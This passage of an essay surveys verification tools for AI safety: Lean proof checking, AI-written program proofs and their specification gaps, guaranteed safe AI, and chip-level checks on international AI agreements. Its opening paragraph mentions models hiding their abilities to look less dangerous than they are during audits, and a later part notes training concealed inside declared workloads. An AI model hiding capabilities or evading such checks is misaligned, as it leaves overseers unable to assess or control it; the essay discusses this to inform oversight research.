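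It may also be hard to tell when the interval has ended. A model that could hide its abilities would look less dangerous than it was. The *Risk Report* lists as limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes and that capabilities might change suddenly with scale. Repeating the same blind audit on each new generation of models would give some warning. If auditors find a smaller share of the planted faults each time, then however the models behave, the tools are not keeping up with them.

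## Verification: checking proofs, programs and agreements

Verification checks a claim against a fixed standard and aims to catch faults that an audit may miss. The word covers three very different tools. A proof checker tests whether a mathematical proof is valid. Program verification proves that software meets a written specification. Compliance verification would let companies or states check that others are keeping an agreement about AI. These tools depend on different things, so they arrive at different times relative to what they check.

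### Proof checkers

A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. In Lean, one of the most widely used checkers, the user writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks them. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the user calls the numbers 2m and 2n and has to justify the step from 2m + 2n to 2(m + n).

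Checking a proof is far easier than finding one. A checker only has to examine the steps it is given, while someone searching for a proof has to choose among a vast number of possible steps, most of which lead nowhere. That is why checkers are much older than AI that can write hard proofs. Nicolaas de Bruijn began one called Automath in 1967, and Lean dates from the mid-2010s. Mathematicians wanted checkers for human proofs that were too long to referee with confidence. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, and the referees would say only that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales and colleagues finished a machine-checked version in 2014.

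In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version for Lean. According to Aaronson, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction. An unfamiliar construction makes a proof harder for a referee to check, but not for Lean's kernel, the program that verifies the proof. SiliconANGLE (2026) wrote of ten earlier OpenAI results with Lean certificates that the proof either compiles or it doesn't, so nobody has to trust the model.

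People still have to check that the formal statement is the right one. The Unique Games Conjecture is about puzzles in which every item needs one of k labels, and each rule links two items so that the label of one fixes the label of the other. The conjecture is that, for large enough k, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where some solution satisfies nearly all the rules from puzzles where no solution satisfies more than a few. If someone had typed "half the rules" instead of "nearly all", Lean would have checked a much weaker theorem that mathematicians had already proved by 2018.

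Lean can't show that a result is new, either. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős, but the solutions were already in the published literature.

The kernel came before the capability it checks because it doesn't depend on that capability. Using the kernel on a proof of this size is harder, because the proof must first be put into a form that a computer can check. Hales's project took over a decade to do this for one proof, whereas OpenAI released the Unique Games proof and its formal version together. The checker probably also brought the capability forward, since a developer can reward a model each time Lean accepts its proof, without a person marking the work. This makes Lean a helpful prerequisite for AI that proves theorems. A similar checker for a dangerous skill could speed up the development of that skill in the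 same way.

### Proving programs correct

A proof can show that a program meets its specification for every input the specification allows, while tests cover only the inputs someone tried. Experts could write such proofs long before AI could, but it took a lot of work. Researchers verified the seL4 operating-system kernel in 2009, and the proof took them roughly 20 person-years for about 8,700 lines of C code.

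AI is quickly reducing the work needed to prove programs correct. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could write programs with proofs from formal specifications, mostly for single functions. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in a language called Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus are easier because automatic solvers fill in much of the proof, but the mix of problems also differed between languages.

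Bursuc and colleagues also reported that success on an older set of Dafny problems rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. The improvement is real, but the comparison overstates it. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the 96% includes every problem that at least one model solved, and the best single model reached about 89%.

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) extended testing to 43 whole repositories with 2,705 human-reviewed specifications. With 90 minutes per repository, GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting met 87.3% of the specifications and completed 27 repositories, while Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so these figures are probably out of date.

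Chains of prerequisites helped predict which specifications were hard. Ye and colleagues took one set of GPT-5.5's finished proofs and counted how many layers of intermediate results each specification rested on. Models in the other runs that required both code and proofs met 83.9% of the specifications that had needed no intermediate results in GPT-5.5's proofs, but only 50.6% of those that had needed four or more layers. A forecaster couldn't have used this count in advance because it requires a finished proof.

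### Saying what the program should do

A proof shows only that a program matches its specification. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the answer be zero or more, a verifier will accept a proof for a program that always returns 0, even though the right answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7. A good specification would require that the answer appear in the list and that no number in the list be larger.

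Vempaty and colleagues also reproduced a published method for generating verified code, using Claude Opus 4.7. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs for one set of simple problems. But 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no condition on what the result should be, so the proofs mostly covered things like whether the program would stop. Only 1.9% linked the result to a separately defined specification. Vempaty and colleagues point out that a proof can still be meaningful without this link, because the author may have written a useful condition directly into the program. In their own system, which requires the link, 11% of verified programs on one benchmark and 15% on another still failed hidden tests.

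*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that specifications are the bottleneck. It took 500 real software issues, such as a chart that cut off part of its plot, and measured how often Claude Opus 4.8 produced a fix that passed hidden tests.

| What the model had besides the issue and the code | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.0% |
| A verifier, with instructions to write its own specification | 83.8% to 85.6% |
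| The location of the fix | 88.2% |
| A verifier and a correct specification | 94.0% to 96.2% |

Giving the model a correct specification eliminated about two-thirds of the failures, but having it write its own did not help. Ma and colleagues had a panel of AI auditors examine specifications that the model wrote from the issue alone, and only 56% passed. Those that failed were usually incomplete. For example, a specification might describe one function perfectly but omit two others that the issue also affected.

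The results show how much a correct specification helps. However, the system that wrote the correct specifications had seen the human fix and the hidden tests, which nobody has when facing a new problem.

Comparing the model's fixes with human ones also showed that the tests were weak. When AI auditors looked for inputs on which the two fixes behaved differently, the share of issues counted as resolved fell from 85.0% to 58.2%, so nearly a third of the fixes that had passed were doubtful. Some of the differences may be harmless, because an issue doesn't always specify what should happen for every input.

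A model that is very good at proofs still needs the right specification, because it can also prove that a program meets the wrong one. Reading the program before writing the specification can make a wrong one more likely. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models faulty code and asked for specifications. When GPT-5.4-mini wrote a specification that let the faulty code through, it was more often because the fault had misled the model than because the specification was too weak (17 cases to 12 in one setting, 21 to 13 in another).

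Better models may still write better specifications. *Intent Formalization* (2026) reports that the conditions GPT-4 wrote were substantially better than GPT-3.5's, and that AI-written conditions caught one in eight real bugs in a collection of large Java projects. Lean can check a proof against a specification, but it is hard to know when the specification itself is good enough, because no program can compare it with what someone had in mind.

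Sometimes people haven't thought about what they want until they see the result. In a few of the repositories that Ye and colleagues tested, models replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler one that was easier to prove correct. The new programs were less efficient but still met every specification, because none had ruled out a loss of efficiency.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark and others proposed extending this approach to AI systems, which they called "guaranteed safe AI". A developer would need a mathematical model of how the system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier to prove that the system stays within the specification, or to limit the probability that it doesn't. The proof could cover a gatekeeper that blocks unsafe actions, so that nobody would have to understand the neural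 network that proposed them, which would avoid the long chain of steps that interpretability needs.

Verification seems achievable for some AI systems. The specification for an AI that controls an electricity grid might require it to keep the frequency between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz, and engineers already have good models of grids. But nobody knows how to write "don't help anyone cause serious harm" as a formula, or how to model everything that people might do with a chatbot's answer.

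Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposal, argued in 2024 that a proof gives guarantees about symbols, not the physical world, and that the most worrying threats from AI are too complex to model. Ma and colleagues had a small version of this problem when they couldn't verify all the existing code that a fix relied on. They made assumptions about that code and tested them by running it on many generated inputs, but nobody can test a model of society this way.

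Supporters can reply that the proposal allows for approximate models and narrower specifications, and that a guarantee about one power grid is still worth having. I think this reply is fair for narrow systems, but it doesn't cover the general-purpose models that cause most of the concern.

The UK's research agency ARIA put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme on the idea. Tegmark also co-authored the vericoding benchmark. Most of the measured progress since 2024 has been in writing proofs. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists specification and verification as separate tasks, which makes sense because verification is advancing much faster. None of the benchmarks described here guarantees how a large AI model will behave.

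### Checking an agreement about AI

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support work with other countries on technical and political tools for deliberately controlling the speed of automated AI development, in case a slowdown became necessary. More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* explains that a company or country that slows down alone may lose its lead, so each needs tools to check that the others are slowing down too.

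*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check how others use large numbers of AI chips. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying.

Much of the technical work is accounting. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which gives it 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm that 6.8 million went on permitted work, 0.4 million remain unexplained. A banned training run that needs 8 million chip-hours would take 20 months using only those unexplained hours. But 20 data centres with the same gap could finish the run in one month if they could train a model together. Progress in training across several sites therefore makes agreements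 harder to check.

Inspectors could check the declared work by re-running a random sample of it. If 5% of the records were false, a random sample of 100 would include at least one false record 99.4% of the time. The harder part is finding somewhere to re-run the work, because both sides would have to trust that the computers there don't leak secrets.

### How long the parts would take

Most of the development times below are estimates from Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). The entry for chip records comes from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

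| Component | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | Available now, if countries grant access |
| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | Under 1 year |
| A register of chips | Near term |
| Recognising workloads from power use and similar signals, with some access to code | Under 2 years, plus months or years to make the equipment |
| Secure processors added to existing chips | 1 to 3 years |
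| New chips with stronger security | 2 to 5 years, including the time to replace older ones |

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) similarly judges that checking AI work in data centres could be possible within a few years, given serious effort. These estimates mostly leave out politics. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political support, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) considers only technical feasibility, not legal or commercial obstacles.

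AI could help design a secure chip and look for weaknesses in it. It can do much less to shorten the months a factory needs to make the chip, or the time it takes to ship and install millions of them. Rival governments also need to be confident that nobody has tampered with the hardware, and they may not trust an AI's assessment. As in the earlier example of slow software installation, fixed delays like these take up a larger share of the total time when everything else speeds up.

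Old chips remain a problem even after secure ones go on sale. If the world's stock of chips doubled every year and all the new ones were secure, the old ones would make up only an eighth of the total after three years. But Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that training becomes about three times as efficient each year. After three years, the old chips could do training that would have taken 27 times as many chips at the start. Automated research might make that number larger.

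If serious work had begun when the letter appeared, secure processors added to existing chips would be ready between mid-2027 and mid-2029, and new chips between mid-2028 and mid-2031. AI 2027 forecasts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and only the earliest date for the added processors is close to that.

Verifying agreements without secure chips may be quicker. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a system that needs no mutually trusted chips and relies instead on guards, inspections and devices that record network traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that enters or leaves a cluster of chips. If either design works, secure chips would be helpful but not necessary. Neither design would find a secret data centre, so whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would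 still be needed.

Governments could make only much cruder checks today. In August the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that a reliable international agreement would currently need intrusive measures such as mass inspections or shutting down data centres. It is easier to confirm that a data centre has no power than that its chips are being used to answer customers' questions and not to train a new model. The institute concluded that, without better tools, controlling the pace of AI development could in practice mean pausing it.

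### Since the letter

The Institute for Progress estimated that barely 50 people worldwide were working on this technology. It proposed a consortium of government and industry, research programmes at DARPA and the National Science Foundation, prizes, and a fully verifiable data centre. These remain proposals, and no US programme on the scale the letter requested seems to have started.

Smaller projects were already under way. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the hardware company Amodo describes its pilot, which records network traffic from a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and re-runs some of the work. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reported measurements from an H200, including some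 taken while training was hidden inside work declared as something else.

In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws also called on the laboratories to immediately set up a pacing framework among themselves.

Even perfect monitoring can't show that an agreement sets the right limits, just as a perfect proof can't show that its specification is correct. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors could confirm that a model used less than some amount of computing, but someone would still have to show that staying below that amount makes the world safer.

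### What a map from 2020 would have shown

| Tool | When it arrives | What a 2020 map would have got right |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checkers | Decades before AI could prove hard theorems | The order, but checkers already existed |
| AI-written proofs about programs | Along with AI that writes good code | The need for both proofs and specifications |
| Technical checks on AI agreements | Probably after AI can automate much of AI research | The components, but not the order |

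A dependency map drawn in 2020 would deserve little credit for including proof checkers, since anyone could see then that Lean existed and that AI couldn't yet prove hard theorems. For software, a careful map would have separated writing a specification from proving that a program meets it, because programmers had known for decades that a program can meet its specification and still do the wrong thing. The map would not have shown that AI would improve much faster at proving than at specifying.

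A map would have helped least with verifying agreements. According to Amodo, the field began in 2020, a month before GPT-3, when researchers from OpenAI, Google and several universities called for work on secure hardware and other ways to make AI development verifiable. So the main components were known, but secure chips and automated AI researchers don't depend on each other, even indirectly, and the map would not have shown which would come first. By Scher and Thiergart's longest estimate, a serious effort that began in 2020 could have put secure chips into wide use by 2025.
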